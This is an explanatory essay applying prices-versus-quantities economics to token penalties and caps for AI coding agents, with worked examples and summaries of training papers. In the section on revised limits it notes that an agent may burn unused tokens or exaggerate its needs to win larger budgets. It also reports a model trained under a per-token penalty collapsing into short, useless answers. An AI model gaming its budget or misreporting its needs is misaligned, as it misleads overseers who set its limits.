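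The penalty's advantage disappears when *v* reaches 3. *v* has no effect if marginal harm is perfectly flat, but when marginal harm is steep, uncertainty about the response makes a bad choice much worse. With *h* at 4 and *v* at 1, the cap's advantage grows from $6 to $14.

All of this assumes that an agent responds unusually only because the value of its tokens really does fall faster or slower than expected. The penalty does worse if the agent misjudges that value. Suppose *b* is 1 on every task, but half the time the agent stays at 6.4 million tokens regardless of the shock, and half the time it overreacts and uses 10.4 or 2.4 million. Its token use follows the same pattern as before, but the cap is now better by $1 because the large swings no longer bring the extra value that justified them. A designer could not tell these situations apart from records of token use alone.

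The level and the slope of marginal value may also be linked. A hard bug might make early tokens more valuable and also make marginal value fall more slowly as more tokens are used. Horan and Shortle (2021), in *The Song Remains Not the Same*, give theoretical reasons to expect such a link in regulated firms' costs. Their numerical examples show that comparing the two slopes can then lead a regulator to choose the wrong instrument.

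### Tasks that pay only when finished

Some tasks are worth nothing until they are complete. Suppose a fix is worth $10 if the agent uses five million tokens and nothing if it uses fewer. The agent uses all five million if the penalty is below $2 per million and none if it is above $2, so no fixed penalty makes it use three million. A cap can hold it to three million, but the agent may use its whole allowance without finishing. At the marginal harm in the flat case, those tokens would do $7.13 of harm for no benefit. The cap doesn't discourage this waste, because the agent faces no penalty for tokens below it. The same problem arose in Avilla's demonstration, where the agent reached its ten-cent cap before it had written a word.

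Stopping partway through such a task is never useful, so the limit should lead the agent to start only the right tasks. Five million tokens do $13.13 of harm. If the fix is worth $20 half the time and $10 the other half, the agent should do only the $20 version. A penalty of $3.60 per million tokens achieves this, because the agent is charged $18 for the task. A cap high enough to allow one version also allows the other, because both need the same number of tokens. The penalty is better than such a cap by about $1.56 per task on average.

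If every task is worth $20 and only the number of tokens needed varies, a cap and a penalty can work equally well. The harm reaches $20 at about seven million tokens. A cap at that level rules out every task that needs more, and so does a penalty of about $2.87 per million tokens. Both work only if the agent knows before starting how many tokens a task needs. Under the cap, the agent also has to avoid starting tasks it cannot finish within the limit.

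An agent that doesn't know how much work remains may do badly under a penalty. Suppose it always believes that one more million tokens will complete a $10 fix. However much it has already spent, the next million will seem worth the $3.60 charge, so it never stops. This worry is realistic because Bai and colleagues found that models tended to use more tokens on problems they failed. A cap would at least limit the loss.

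Marginal value can also have flat stretches. Weitzman discusses producers with only a few techniques, whose marginal cost is constant until they have to switch to another. An agent might likewise have only a few ways of fixing a bug, such as changing one file or rewriting a larger part of the program. If tokens between five and eight million are worth exactly $3.60 per million, a penalty of $3.59 per million leads the agent to use eight million, and a penalty of $3.61 leads it to use five. On such a stretch, the formula gives the cap an unlimited advantage. Where marginal value drops suddenly between flat stretches, small changes in the penalty don't affect use, and neither instrument has an advantage.

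### A sudden loss at high use

Harm can also rise suddenly at a threshold. Suppose that using more than eight million tokens crashes the shared server and costs other people $100. Under the penalty of $3.60, the agent uses 8.4 million tokens on every hard bug, so it crashes the server on half of its tasks, for an expected loss of $50 per task. Under the cap of 6.4 million, it never crashes the server. The $1.50 that the penalty gained from flexible use is far smaller than the $50 loss.

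Weitzman expected jumps like this wherever different activities have to fit together. If a factory makes too few specialised ball bearings, the machines and materials that need them stand idle all along the production line. If it makes too many, the extras go into storage at little cost. Keeping a reserve of bearings changes the point at which a shortfall stops production, but a large enough shortfall still stops it. A server shared by several programs can be similar. An agent that uses less than its share of memory leaves some idle, but one that uses slightly more can crash every program on the machine. Spare memory only changes the point at which this happens.

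Weitzman also used the formula's extreme cases to argue that prices can be a disastrous choice "far more often than quantities can". The cap's advantage grows without limit if marginal harm becomes very steep or marginal value becomes very flat. The penalty's advantage grows without limit only if both lines become nearly flat and marginal harm is the flatter of the two.

The crashing server supports this argument less than it seems to, because a designer who knows about the threshold can raise the penalty to $4. The agent then uses eight million tokens on a hard bug and four million on an easy one, the server never crashes, and the penalty is still better than the cap by $1.40. The danger is a shock that the designer did not allow for. If one bug in fifty raises marginal value by $5, the agent uses 11 million tokens on it and crashes the server, which makes the cap better again by about 40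 cents. If a task's stakes were high enough, the agent would exceed any threshold that a fixed penalty was meant to protect, but an enforced cap would still stop it.

But a cap works only if the designer sets it below the threshold. If the server crashes at six million tokens and nobody knows this, an agent that works up to a cap of 6.4 million crashes it on every task and loses $100 each time. An agent under the $3.60 penalty crashes it only on hard bugs, so its average loss is $50.

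When the designer doesn't know where the threshold is, each additional million tokens has some chance of crossing it. Suppose the loss is $7 and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between three and ten million. Each million tokens in that range then has a one-in-seven chance of causing the loss, which adds $1 to marginal harm throughout that range. The designer should lower the cap to 5.6 million or raise the penalty to $4.40, but the penalty is still $1.50 better than the cap. An unknown threshold favours the cap only if the chance of crossing it grows as use rises, or if the loss is so large that the designer should avoid the whole range.

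If the loss is $100, each million tokens between three and ten million adds about $14 of expected harm, which is more than the tokens are ever worth, so the agent should never use more than three million. A cap of three million achieves this on every task. A penalty would have to be $9 per million to stop the agent there on a hard bug, and at that rate the agent would use no tokens on an easy one. The cap is better by about $6.20. Weitzman's argument is therefore strongest when a disaster is possible and the designer knows a safe level of use.

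### When nobody knows which tasks do the harm

A designer can correct the formula for covariance only by estimating that covariance. In *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation*, Kang studies a regulator without that estimate. The users of a good differ in how much they want it and in how much harm they do with each unit. The regulator knows the distribution of demand and the average harm per unit, but not whether heavy users do more or less harm per unit than light users.

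Kang lets the regulator choose any schedule of charges, including rates that change with use and an infinite charge above some amount, which amounts to a ceiling. All users face the same schedule. The regulator cannot use it to separate harmful users from harmless ones who want the same amount, because the harm falls on other people and gives a user no reason to choose differently. Kang judges each schedule by its net benefit in the worst case, meaning the most damaging link between demand and harm that the regulator's information allows.

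For a harmful good, the best schedule is a ceiling with no charge for use below it if the regulator doesn't know how value and harm are linked, or knows that heavy users tend to do more harm per unit. If the regulator knows that heavy users tend to do less harm per unit, the best schedule is a uniform tax equal to the average harm.

The result follows from the worst case. If the link between value and harm could be anything, the worst case is that the heaviest users do all the harm. Total harm then depends on how much those users consume, so the regulator limits them and has no reason to restrict anyone else. If heavy users cannot be more harmful per unit than others, the worst case is that everyone does the same harm per unit. Harm then depends only on total use, and Pigou's tax works well in that situation.

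In a simplified version of the coding example, marginal harm doesn't rise with use on any given task and averages $3.60 per million tokens across hard and easy bugs. If all the harm comes from hard bugs, marginal harm is $7.20 per million tokens on hard bugs and zero on easy ones.

| Which tasks do the harm | Net benefit under the $3.60 penalty ($) | Net benefit under the 6.4 million cap ($) |
|---|---|---|
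| Hard bugs do all of it | 15.28 | 20.48 |
| Hard and easy bugs do the same per token | 22.48 | 20.48 |
| Easy bugs do all of it | 29.68 | 20.48 |

The cap gives $20.48 in every row because the agent uses the same number of tokens on every task, so it doesn't matter which tasks are harmful. A designer who cares only about the worst case therefore chooses the cap. If the designer can rule out hard bugs doing more harm per token, the worst remaining outcome under the penalty is $22.48, and the penalty is better.

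Kang also applies the argument to a single industry with uncertain costs, which is closer to one agent that faces varied tasks. Here the marginal benefit of cutting pollution doesn't depend on how much the industry cuts, so *h* is zero and Weitzman's formula favours a price. Kang's worst-case rule still selects a fixed quantity, because the regulator prepares for the worst possible correlation between the shocks, while Weitzman's formula treats them as independent.

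A designer who maximises expected value would instead weight the worst case by its probability. Net benefit is linear in the expected harm from each kind of task, so this designer can average the rows of the table. If hard bugs and easy bugs are equally likely to do all the harm, the penalty's net benefit averages $22.48, which is $2 more than the cap's. The cap does better only if the probability that hard bugs do all the harm is more than about 28 percentage points higher than the probability that easy bugs do. On this view, not knowing the direction of the link between value and harm is no reason to choose a cap.

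This reply is persuasive for a designer who runs thousands of small tasks, because the gains and losses average out. It is less persuasive when the designer has no basis for estimating the probabilities, or when one bad outcome would be hard to recover from. Kang acknowledges that the single-industry result has "limited normative scope". It describes what a regulator would do if it had little information and wanted to guarantee a minimum level of welfare.

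The assumption that the designer knows average harm is stronger than it looks. Kang argues that regulators can often estimate averages from aggregate data even when they cannot measure individuals. An operator could divide the total cost of delays by the total number of tokens, but this average gives heavy users more weight, while Kang's result requires one that weights all users equally. If hard bugs do all the harm in the example, an operator using the $3.60 penalty would measure an average harm of about $4.73 per million tokens, although the average across tasks is $3.60. Under a cap that binds on every task, the two averages are the same.

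Kang cites research on alcohol, exhaust emissions and traffic accidents as evidence that harm can be concentrated among heavy users. This includes a finding that 8% of American drinkers account for 51% of all drinks, which shows only that consumption is concentrated. The choice of instrument depends on whether heavy users do more harm per unit, as they would if the tenth drink of the evening is more dangerous than the first.

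For coding agents, the choice between a penalty and a cap may depend on which harm the designer has in mind. Long sessions repeat much old text, for which providers often charge less, so the bill per token could be lower on the heaviest tasks. This would favour a penalty. If long sessions tend to happen when a server is already crowded, each token could add more delay, which would favour a cap.

Even a rough idea of how large the harm per token can be changes the result. For a good that benefits other people, Kang shows that a regulator who knows the upper and lower limits of the benefit per unit should pay a high subsidy on the first units and a lower one on the rest. By the same reasoning, a harmful good should carry a low charge up to some level of use and a higher one above it. If the designer of the coding agent knows that harm is between $2.60 and $4.60 per million tokens, a suitable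 penalty is $2.60 per million for the first 6.4 million tokens and $4.60 per million after that. The agent then uses 7.4 million tokens on a hard bug and 5.4 million on an easy one. In the worst case, this is 50 cents per task better than the flat $3.60 penalty or the cap, which do equally well.

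## Harm that builds up and limits that can be revised

Weitzman's formula assumes that each task is separate and that the designer sets the penalty or cap only once. But some harm lasts long after the task that caused it, and designers can revise a limit that works badly. Either fact can reverse the choice between a penalty and a cap.

Flow harm depends on the current rate of an activity, while stock harm depends on how much has built up. Soot in the air causes flow harm because it soon settles or blows away. Carbon dioxide causes stock harm because the climate responds to emissions accumulated over many decades.

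### Why accumulated carbon seems to favour a tax

*Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* (Newell and Pizer, 1998) adapts Weitzman's model to harm that depends on the accumulated stock of a pollutant. It estimates that the atmosphere holds 170 billion tonnes of carbon above the natural level, and that annual emissions are 5 billion tonnes. If one year's emissions are 10% higher than expected, the stock grows by only an extra 0.3%, so the harm from another tonne barely changes. In Weitzman's terms, *h* is very small, which favours a price over a quantity limit.

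However, the extra tonnes go on doing harm for decades, and the comparison has to count all of it. With the symbols used for the agent, Newell and Pizer's formula is

Δ = σ²(*b* − *hPR*)/(2*b*²)

where *h* is now the slope of the harm done in a single year and *P* adds up the later years:

*P* = (1 + *r*)/[(1 + *r*) − (1 − *d*)²(1 + *g*)]

*r* is the discount rate, *d* is the share of the stock that decays each year and *g* is the rate at which the slope of harm grows. With the values Newell and Pizer chose (5%, 0.83% and 2.5%), *P* is about 25. *R* is 1 when cost surprises in different years are unrelated and larger when surprises persist, because errors in emissions then add up instead of cancelling out. If the whole stock decays within the year, both factors equal 1 and the formula is the same as Weitzman's.

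Multiplying *h* by 25 makes little difference for carbon, because *h* is so small to begin with. For a cap to do as well as a tax, marginal harm would have to rise 7,300 times as steeply as Newell and Pizer estimated under a one-year policy, and 360 times as steeply under a forty-year policy. They calculated that a tax yields over three times the net benefit of a cap in the first year, nearly five times over ten years, and a little over twice over forty years. They expected caps to become the better choice eventually, because harm grows over time and technology makes emissions cheaper to cut.

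The size of the stock also links the choice between a price and a cap to how strict the limit should be. If marginal harm is proportional to the stock, the slope of marginal harm equals marginal harm divided by the stock. When the stock is large, the slope can be steep enough to favor a cap only if marginal harm is enormous, in which case nearly all emissions should stop. Newell and Pizer therefore thought it inconsistent to use a cap for a modest reduction, such as the roughly 5% cut in global emissions implied by the Kyoto Protocol. But this argument can fail when the stock is less than about twenty times the annual flow, and many of the stocks an agent creates start at zero.

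Suppose the coding agent leaves log files on a shared disk, and marginal harm is proportional to the space they take up. If the disk already holds the logs from 640 million tokens and marginal harm is $3.60 per million tokens, each further million raises marginal harm by about half a cent. The penalty is then better than the cap by $1.99 per task, almost the $2 advantage it would have if marginal harm were constant. If the disk starts empty and the first 6.4 million tokens bring marginal harm to $3.60, each million raises it by 56 cents, and the penalty's advantage is about 88 cents per task.

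### Which of an agent's harms accumulate

Load on a shared server is close to a pure flow, although a queue of delayed requests can outlast the agent's work, usually by minutes. Money spent from a project's fund is a stock, as are the personal data an agent gathers, the accounts it opens on outside services and the copies it makes of files or programs. These stocks decay at different rates. An operator can delete old logs every week and close unused accounts, but cannot take back data that an outsider has already read.

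The kind of harm determines what period a limit should cover. For a flow, the designer needs a limit per step or per minute, because a lifetime total would let the agent use a month's tokens in one hour. For a stock, limits on single steps or tasks are not enough, because an agent allowed to open two accounts per task can have 200 after a hundred tasks without breaking its limit.

A penalty on each step can still work for stock harm because one step adds little to the stock, which is also why an annual carbon tax can work. This reason weakens the longer the penalty stays unchanged. Suppose the agent fixes 100 bugs under one penalty, and the harm depends only on the total logs left at the end. Marginal harm is $3.60 per million tokens at the expected total of 640 million and rises by 1.5 cents with each further million. If the bugs vary in difficulty independently, the errors mostly cancel,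 and the penalty is $1.97 per task better than a cap of 6.4 million tokens per task.

But the designer may have misjudged the whole codebase, so that every bug is hard or every bug is easy. The agent under the penalty then uses 840 or 440 million tokens in total, and the cap is better by $1 per task. With these slopes, the cap is better for this kind of error whenever the same penalty must cover at least 67 tasks.

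### Surprises that last

*Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed* (Karp and Traeger, 2018) accepts that marginal harm from carbon is nearly flat but disputes that this is enough to favor a tax over a quantity limit. A new technology that makes emissions cheaper to cut this year also makes them cheaper to cut later. Future emissions fall, the future stock is smaller, and a tonne emitted today does less harm. The technology thus lowers both the value of emitting and the harm it does, but a fixed tax does not fall with the harm, so firms paying it cut their emissions by more than they should.

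The earlier correction for covariance applies here. A cap can be better than a price even when the marginal harm line is flat, if that line shifts by more than half as much as marginal value does.

When firms adopt a new technology slowly, it reduces future costs by more than current ones, which makes the shift in harm relatively larger. With limits revised every five years and a discount rate of 1.5%, Karp and Traeger found the cap better if firms adopt less than about 30% of an innovation in the first five years. They estimate that share at about 30%, so the two policies perform nearly equally well. With a discount rate of 0.5%, the cap was better at every speed of adoption.

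An agent's stock harms could behave in the same way. If a codebase turns out to be full of hard bugs, the agent will keep filling the disk with logs, and the space it uses today will be needed more later. Today's logs then do more harm at the same time as today's tokens are more useful. A designer who relies on the carbon result to justify a penalty should first ask whether surprises like this are likely to last.

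### Close to a threshold

Newell and Pizer's result also depends on how far away any threshold is. They discuss the possibility that melting polar ice raises sea levels sharply. If that threshold is far off, decay and discounting make this year's errors less important, and a price now followed by a cap later may be the best plan. If it is near, they favour an immediate cap.

Suppose the server crashes when the shared disk is full. The harm from adding logs then depends on how much space is left. If the disk has room for the logs from 500 million tokens, it hardly matters whether the next bug takes 4.4 or 8.4 million. If it has room for only eight million, one hard bug, which takes 8.4 million under the $3.60 penalty, crashes the server, as in the earlier example of a server with a fixed limit.

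A designer can therefore use a penalty while the disk has plenty of room and switch to a cap before it fills up. When to switch depends on how often the designer checks the disk. Ten hard bugs under this penalty use 84 million tokens, so a designer who checks after every ten tasks should switch while there is still room for at least 84 million more.

### Budgets that carry over

Emissions markets usually let firms save unused permits for later (banking), and some also let them use future permits early (borrowing). The equivalent for the coding agent is a budget of 12.8 million tokens for two bugs instead of 6.4 million for each. If the first bug is hard and the second easy, the agent can use 8.4 million on the first and 4.4 million on the second.

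Weitzman showed in 2018 that, for flow harm, carrying tokens over between periods never does better than the better of a fixed penalty and separate fixed caps, if the regulator fixes the total in advance. Carrying tokens over changes use in the same direction as a penalty, but by less on average, because the total cannot change. If that flexibility is worth having, the penalty provides more of it, and if it does too much harm, separate caps avoid it.

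Gerlagh and Heijmans (2021), in *Regulating Stock Externalities*, found a different ranking of policies when only the final total matters. Moving tokens from one task to another then does no additional harm, so a shared budget is always better than separate caps. The table applies both results to two bugs, each independently hard or easy. It shows the combined gain for both bugs over separate caps, assuming that the curves are straight lines and the agent knows both difficulties in advance.

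| Type of harm | Rise in marginal harm per million tokens ($) | Gain from a $3.60 penalty ($) | Gain from a shared budget ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 0.25 | 3 | 1.50 |
| Flow | 4 | −12 | −6 |
| Stock | 0.25 | 3 | 2 |
| Stock | 4 | −12 | 2 |

For stock harm, the shared budget works better than the penalty once marginal harm rises by more than 50 cents per million tokens. Weitzman thought the marginal harm from a stock is nearly flat within one regulatory period, so a price would still work better than both kinds of quantity limit. That may be right for carbon, but it is less convincing for a nearly full disk.

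The assumption that the agent knows in advance how hard both bugs are favors the shared budget. If the agent learns how hard the second bug is only after finishing the first, the gain from sharing the budget in the stock cases falls from $2 to $1.

If the agent fixes the first bug with tokens to spare, that bug was probably easier than expected, and the next one may be too. Gerlagh and Heijmans propose responding to saved allowances by changing the supply of new ones, as the EU's carbon market does through a reserve, without changing the saved ones. If difficulty persists fully from one bug to the next, each million tokens saved on the first should reduce the total for both by two million. If the first bug's difficulty doesn't help predict the second's, the reduction should be less than one million.

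### When users expect the limit to change

The American market in permits for sulphur dioxide shows how a limit can change behaviour before it takes effect. In 2004 the government began to discuss tighter rules for 2010. Firms could save permits until then, so the price of permits rose immediately, which increased the reward for cutting pollution. Under a tax, the prospect of a higher rate in 2010 would not have changed the rate that firms paid in 2004.

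Pizer and Prest (2016), in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, model a regulator who sets a limit, learns about costs and harm, and then revises the limit. Firms foresee the revision and can move permits between periods. Under these conditions, the regulator can reach the best possible outcome with permits, and a tax is never better.

In the flat case of the running example, suppose two bugs are either both hard or both easy, and the best use on a hard one is 8 million tokens. The designer allows 6.4 million for the first bug, learns that it is hard, and allows 9.6 million for the second, which is 8 million plus the 1.6 million shortfall on the first. An agent that expects this borrows the 1.6 million from the second allowance and uses exactly 8 million on each bug. If the bugs are easy, the second allowance is 3.2 million, and the agent saves 1.6 million from the first so that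 it can use 4.8 million on each.

A revised penalty does almost as well here. At $3.60, the agent uses 8.4 million tokens on the first hard bug, which costs 10 cents compared with the best level. The designer then raises the penalty to $4. But when marginal harm is steep, the mistake on the first bug costs $6.40. Uncertainty about harm now matters too, even if it is unrelated to value, because the agent with a transferable budget can respond to news about harm before the designer does. In the flat case, a $1 surprise in marginal harm adds 40 cents to the penalty's loss.

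For climate policy, Pizer and Prest estimate the advantage of permits over a tax at $175 million if governments revise their policies every year, and at about $2.4 billion over five years if they revise them every five years. They based the size of the surprises on the US government's estimate of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide, which rose from $24 to $37 in three years. Karp and Traeger object that this calculation leaves out a central feature of climate change, the effect of emissions on marginal harm.

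The advantage also depends on revisions improving the policy. After 2006 the American government reconsidered its sulphur dioxide plan, courts threw it out, and the permit price fell to zero well before 2010. A tax would have kept the old incentive in place until the rules changed. Pizer and Prest call such influences political noise, and in their model a price is better when the noise varies more than the useful news. They thought this plausible for climate policy. According to the abstract of the published version, *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* (2019), prices also do better if firms predict revisions badly.

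In the flat example, noise of more than 50 cents per million tokens in either direction makes the penalty better. A manager who cuts every token budget at the end of a bad quarter could easily cause that much noise.

Another problem with applying this model to agents is that a single agent may be able to influence the next limit. Pizer and Prest assume that no firm tries to do this, which is reasonable when there are many small firms. If unused tokens lead to a smaller budget next time, an agent rewarded over many tasks does better by using them up. An agent may also exaggerate its needs when it requests a larger budget. Weitzman pointed out in 1974 that producers have an incentive to distort information while the planner is still deciding, under prices as well as quantities. If a designer raised the cap for every agent that asked, the cap would soon stop limiting use.

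### How much fast revision helps

A designer could re-estimate the penalty after each batch of tasks instead of adjusting budgets. Hoel and Karp (2001), in *Taxes versus Quotas for a Stock Pollutant*, studied the equivalent for pollution, assuming that firms cannot carry quotas over and that cost surprises do not persist. Under a quota, the stock grows exactly as planned, so the regulator learns nothing by watching it. Being able to revise the policy therefore helps only under a tax, where the regulator can respond if the stock turns out higher than expected. Similarly, the designer would raise an agent's penalty after a run of hard bugs had left more logs than usual.

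Hoel and Karp calculated how steep marginal harm must be, relative to the marginal value of emitting, before a quota is better than a tax. With yearly decisions, letting the regulator revise the tax raised this threshold ratio from 0.04 to 0.54. With decisions every ten years, the threshold rose only from 0.004 to 0.009. Their estimates of the actual ratio for carbon were no higher than 0.00002, so the tax was better in every case.

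Weitzman wrote in 1974 that in the extreme case, where planners could adjust a limit continually and producers would respond at once, the choice between prices and quantities would depend on "other factors". In Hoel and Karp's model, the difference between the two disappears as the interval between revisions gets shorter. The gain from letting firms respond to their costs under a tax shrinks in proportion to the interval, but the extra harm from an unpredictable stock shrinks with the square of the interval. The tax is therefore only very slightly better at very short intervals.

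A designer can change an agent's cap within seconds, because the cap is a setting in the surrounding software. A penalty may take longer to change, since an agent trained to economise at one rate may need more training to adjust to a new one, unless it has learned to respond to a rate given in its instructions.

Changing a limit quickly helps only if the designer also learns quickly. Server load is visible at once, so a designer could raise the charge as the queue grows, much as the Ethereum blockchain adjusts its fees automatically. This comes close to Weitzman's extreme case. The value of the agent's work is much harder to observe. Tests may not show whether a fix works until the agent has finished, and the company may not find out for weeks whether customers needed it. Resetting the budget every second before that information arrives doesn't solve the original problem.

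Some harm also happens before anyone can revise a limit. An agent that uses two million tokens a minute uses 100,000 in three seconds, which is a small error on a task that needs several million. In that time it could also email a customer database to the wrong person or pay a fraudulent invoice. The designer has to limit such actions in advance, for example with a cap of zero until a person approves each one.

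## One budget for many agents or tasks

A company may run fifty coding agents at once, each on a different bug, all sharing one server or one monthly bill. The designer has to decide how much the agents may use in total and how to divide it. Separate caps fix each agent's share in advance. Applying the same penalty rate to every agent lets those with more valuable work use more, and a shared cap can do the same while holding the total fixed.

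### Why more users favour a price

Suppose two agents work under separate caps of 6.4 million tokens, one on a hard bug and one on an easy bug. Further tokens are worth $5.60 per million on the hard bug and $1.60 per million on the easy one, so the company would gain by moving tokens from the easy bug to the hard one. Under a penalty of $3.60 per million tokens, moving tokens would gain nothing, because both agents stop where further tokens are worth exactly $3.60 per million. Weitzman describes the same advantage for producers, where a single price leads low-cost producers to make more and high-cost producers to make less, even if the planner doesn't know which is which.

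Total use is also steadier with many agents. If their bugs vary in difficulty independently, high use on some offsets low use on others, so average use per agent varies less than use on any one bug.

To put this into the formula, suppose the company buys server capacity in proportion to the number of agents, *n*. Let *h* now be the rise in marginal harm when every agent uses another million tokens. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two agents' value shocks, which is 1 if the shocks always match and 0 if they are unrelated. Weitzman's result for many similar producers then gives the penalty's advantage over separate caps, per agent, as

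Δ = σ²[*b* − *h*(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)]/(2*b*²)

The factor after *h* measures how much the average shock varies compared with a single agent's shock. With one agent, or with shocks that always match, the factor equals 1 and the formula is the same as the original. Otherwise it is less than 1. The table applies the formula to the steep case of the running example, where *b* is 1, *h* is 4 and σ² is 4. A positive figure means the penalty does better.

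| Number of agents | Advantage if ρ = 0 ($) | If ρ = 0.1 ($) | If ρ = 0.5 ($) | If ρ = 1 ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.00 | −6.00 | −6.00 | −6.00 |
| 2 | −2.00 | −2.40 | −4.00 | −6.00 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 0.48 | −2.40 | −6.00 |
| 100 | 1.92 | 1.13 | −2.04 | −6.00 |

Ten agents are enough to reverse a strong recommendation for caps if their shocks are unrelated, but no number is enough if the shocks have a correlation of 0.5. In a very large group, the penalty does better only if the correlation ρ is below *b*/*h*, which is 0.25 here.

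The result depends on capacity growing with the number of agents. If the company adds agents to the same server, each one makes marginal harm rise more steeply for the group as a whole. The penalty's advantage per agent then stays at its single-agent level when the shocks are uncorrelated, and falls with each new agent when they are positively correlated.

### Copies of the same model

Weitzman expected ρ to be close to 1 when producers are alike and use similar technology. Copies of one model are more alike than any two factories, which seems to favour caps. But much of an agent's value shock comes from its task, so fifty identical agents working on unrelated bugs could have nearly independent shocks.

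Correlation comes from whatever the tasks have in common. The whole codebase may be messier than the designer thought, an outage may make every fix urgent, or a new version of the AI model may get more out of each token on every task. A designer could estimate the effect of correlation from records of use under a fixed penalty, by dividing the variance of the group's average use by the variance of a single agent's use. In the economic model this ratio equals ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*, so the penalty is better than separate caps if the ratio is below *b*/*h*.

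Copies of one model are also likely to share errors of judgment. Suppose every copy overestimates the value of further tokens by $2 per million. On a bug of average difficulty, each copy uses 8.4 million tokens under the $3.60 penalty instead of 6.4 million, at a cost of $2.50 per task in the flat case and $10 in the steep one. Running more copies does not average out this shared error. Bai and colleagues found that models tend to use more tokens on problems they fail, so a batch of bugs beyond the model's ability could raise every copy's use at the same time.

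The designer can cap some agents and charge others. Weitzman shows that when shocks are independent, a planner can choose a price or a quantity for each producer separately by comparing that producer's slopes. In his example, the same fish comes from a large lake and a small pond. Costs are nearly flat at the lake and curve upwards at the pond, so the best policy is a quota for the lake and a price for the pond. By the same reasoning, a company could cap long research sessions, where marginal value falls very slowly, and charge its bug-fixing agents a penalty.

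### Sharing a fixed total

A shared cap gives much of the benefit of a price while keeping the total fixed. The earlier budget of 12.8 million tokens for two bugs works the same way when two agents share it at once. If one bug is hard and the other easy, giving 8.4 million tokens to the hard one and 4.4 million to the easy one makes marginal value $3.60 on both. This split yields $4 more value than separate caps of 6.4 million each, and it adds no harm if harm depends only on the total.

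Over many tasks, a shared cap gains σ²(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/*n*)/(2*b*) per agent compared with separate caps. With ten agents and unrelated shocks, the gain is $1.80. In the flat case, the penalty gains $1.95 over separate caps, so the shared cap achieves 92% of the penalty's gain. In the steep case, the shared cap still gains $1.80, while the penalty gains only $1.20.

The remaining difference between the penalty and the shared cap is Weitzman's original formula multiplied by ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*, so the comparison of slopes now applies only to the average shock. Weitzman makes this point in a footnote on Dales's proposal for pollution permits, where he says that fixing the total by command and dividing it by price is better in theory than giving each firm its own quota, but the planner still has to decide whether a price or a quantity controls the total better.

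A shared cap also protects against all the copies making the same error. If every copy overestimates the value of its tokens by $2 per million, they all request more, but the total can't grow and each copy's share stays the same. The price at which their total demand equals the cap rises from $3.60 to $5.60.

Firms find that price by trading permits for money, while a designer could have a program raise or lower an internal charge until the agents' requests add up to the total. This works well only if a dollar is worth the same to every agent. Weitzman's *Is the price system or rationing more effective* (1977) compares selling a fixed supply at one price with giving everyone an equal ration. Selling works better when needs vary widely, but rationing works better when incomes vary widely, because rich buyers can then outbid people who need the good more.

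Agents have no incomes, but designers may have trained them on scores with different scales, which has an effect similar to unequal incomes. Suppose half the agents react to a $1 charge as if it were 40 cents and the other half as if it were $1.60. In the running example, Weitzman's formula then implies that equal rations come closer to the best division than a price does. If the figures are 50 cents and $1.50, the price is slightly better.

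Pooling causes a more serious problem when the harm depends on how much each task uses. Suppose each task runs on its own machine, which crashes if the task uses more than 8 million tokens, and a crash loses the company $100. Separate caps of 6.4 million prevent any crash. The shared cap lets the hard bug use 8.4 million, so the company gains $4 from pooling but loses $100 from the crash. Adding a ceiling of 8 million per task to the shared cap would prevent this. The tasks would then use 8 million and 4.8 million, and the company would still gain $3.84.

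When harm rises smoothly, using a million tokens on one task raises the marginal harm of further use on that task by an amount called the *own slope*, and raises the marginal harm of use on the other task by the *cross slope*. Pooling the two budgets helps if *b* is greater than the own slope minus the cross slope. On a shared server, tokens from either task cause the same delay, so the two slopes are equal and pooling always helps. On separate machines, the cross slope is zero, which gives the familiar condition that *b* must exceed *h*.

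### Finding the price that fits a budget

Machine-learning researchers often write a budget as a constraint, maximising expected reward while keeping average use at or below *B*. The standard method turns the constraint into a charge, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts it during training. The charge goes up when average use is above *B* and goes down when it is below, though never below zero.

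In the running example, the budget is 6.4 million tokens, and the agent uses 10 million on average when there is no charge. Suppose the designer starts with no charge and repeatedly raises it by 50 cents for each million tokens of average use over the budget. The charge first rises to $1.80, and average use falls to 8.2 million. The charge then rises to $2.70, then to about $3.15, and so on towards $3.60, which is the shadow price of the budget. The designer can find this price without knowing the marginal value curve, but the method doesn't help the designer choose the budget.

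In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two small open reasoning models this way on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They set the budget for the average answer, so hard problems could use more tokens than easy ones. Their first version penalized every token, and the model soon began giving extremely short, useless answers. The final version penalizes only tokens above the budget. It also limits the multiplier, because a high enough penalty would make a short wrong answer score better than a long correct one.

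With a budget of 2,000 tokens, one model's answers became 52% shorter across four mathematics tests, while accuracy fell only from 51.1% to 50.3%. The other model, with a budget of 1,500, used 71% fewer tokens and lost about two percentage points of accuracy. Under a rival method with a fixed penalty, the first model had 47.2% accuracy and longer answers, though testing a single penalty doesn't show how well a better-chosen penalty would have worked. The table gives the first model's results at several budgets.

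| Training budget (tokens) | Average use in testing | Average use on the AIME competition | Accuracy over four tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length training | 5,176 | 8,140 | 51.1 |
| 2,000 | 2,462 | 3,976 | 50.3 |
| 1,750 | 2,410 | 3,803 | 49.1 |
| 1,500 | 2,119 | 3,458 | 48.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,643 | 2,665 | 47.1 |

Average use was above the budget in every row. It had stayed close to the budget during training, but the tests included harder problems and allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 4,000. The multiplier acts as a price that no longer adjusts once training ends, so a harder set of tasks raises total use, just as a common shock does under a fixed penalty.

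The table also implies a rough shadow price of about four percentage points per thousand tokens, since the model used about 820 more tokens per answer at the largest budget than at the smallest and gained 3.2 points. The gains between neighbouring rows are too uneven to show whether the shadow price falls as the budget grows.

An average budget, unlike a hard cap on each run, allows a single run to go far over the average. An agent that uses 5.4 million tokens on each of 99 bugs and 105.4 million on the hundredth meets an average budget of 6.4 million. That may be fine for controlling a monthly bill, but the last run would crash a machine that can handle only eight million tokens.

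*CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to three resources at once. Its system answers questions by searching a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between people, films and other things. One agent edits the part of the graph under consideration, another follows paths through it, and a third chooses the text to pass to a language model. Edits, search steps (a stand-in for delay) and tokens each have their own multiplier, which the researchers treat as a price. At the optimum, each multiplier is the shadow price of its budget, so an operator can see which limit is constraining the system.

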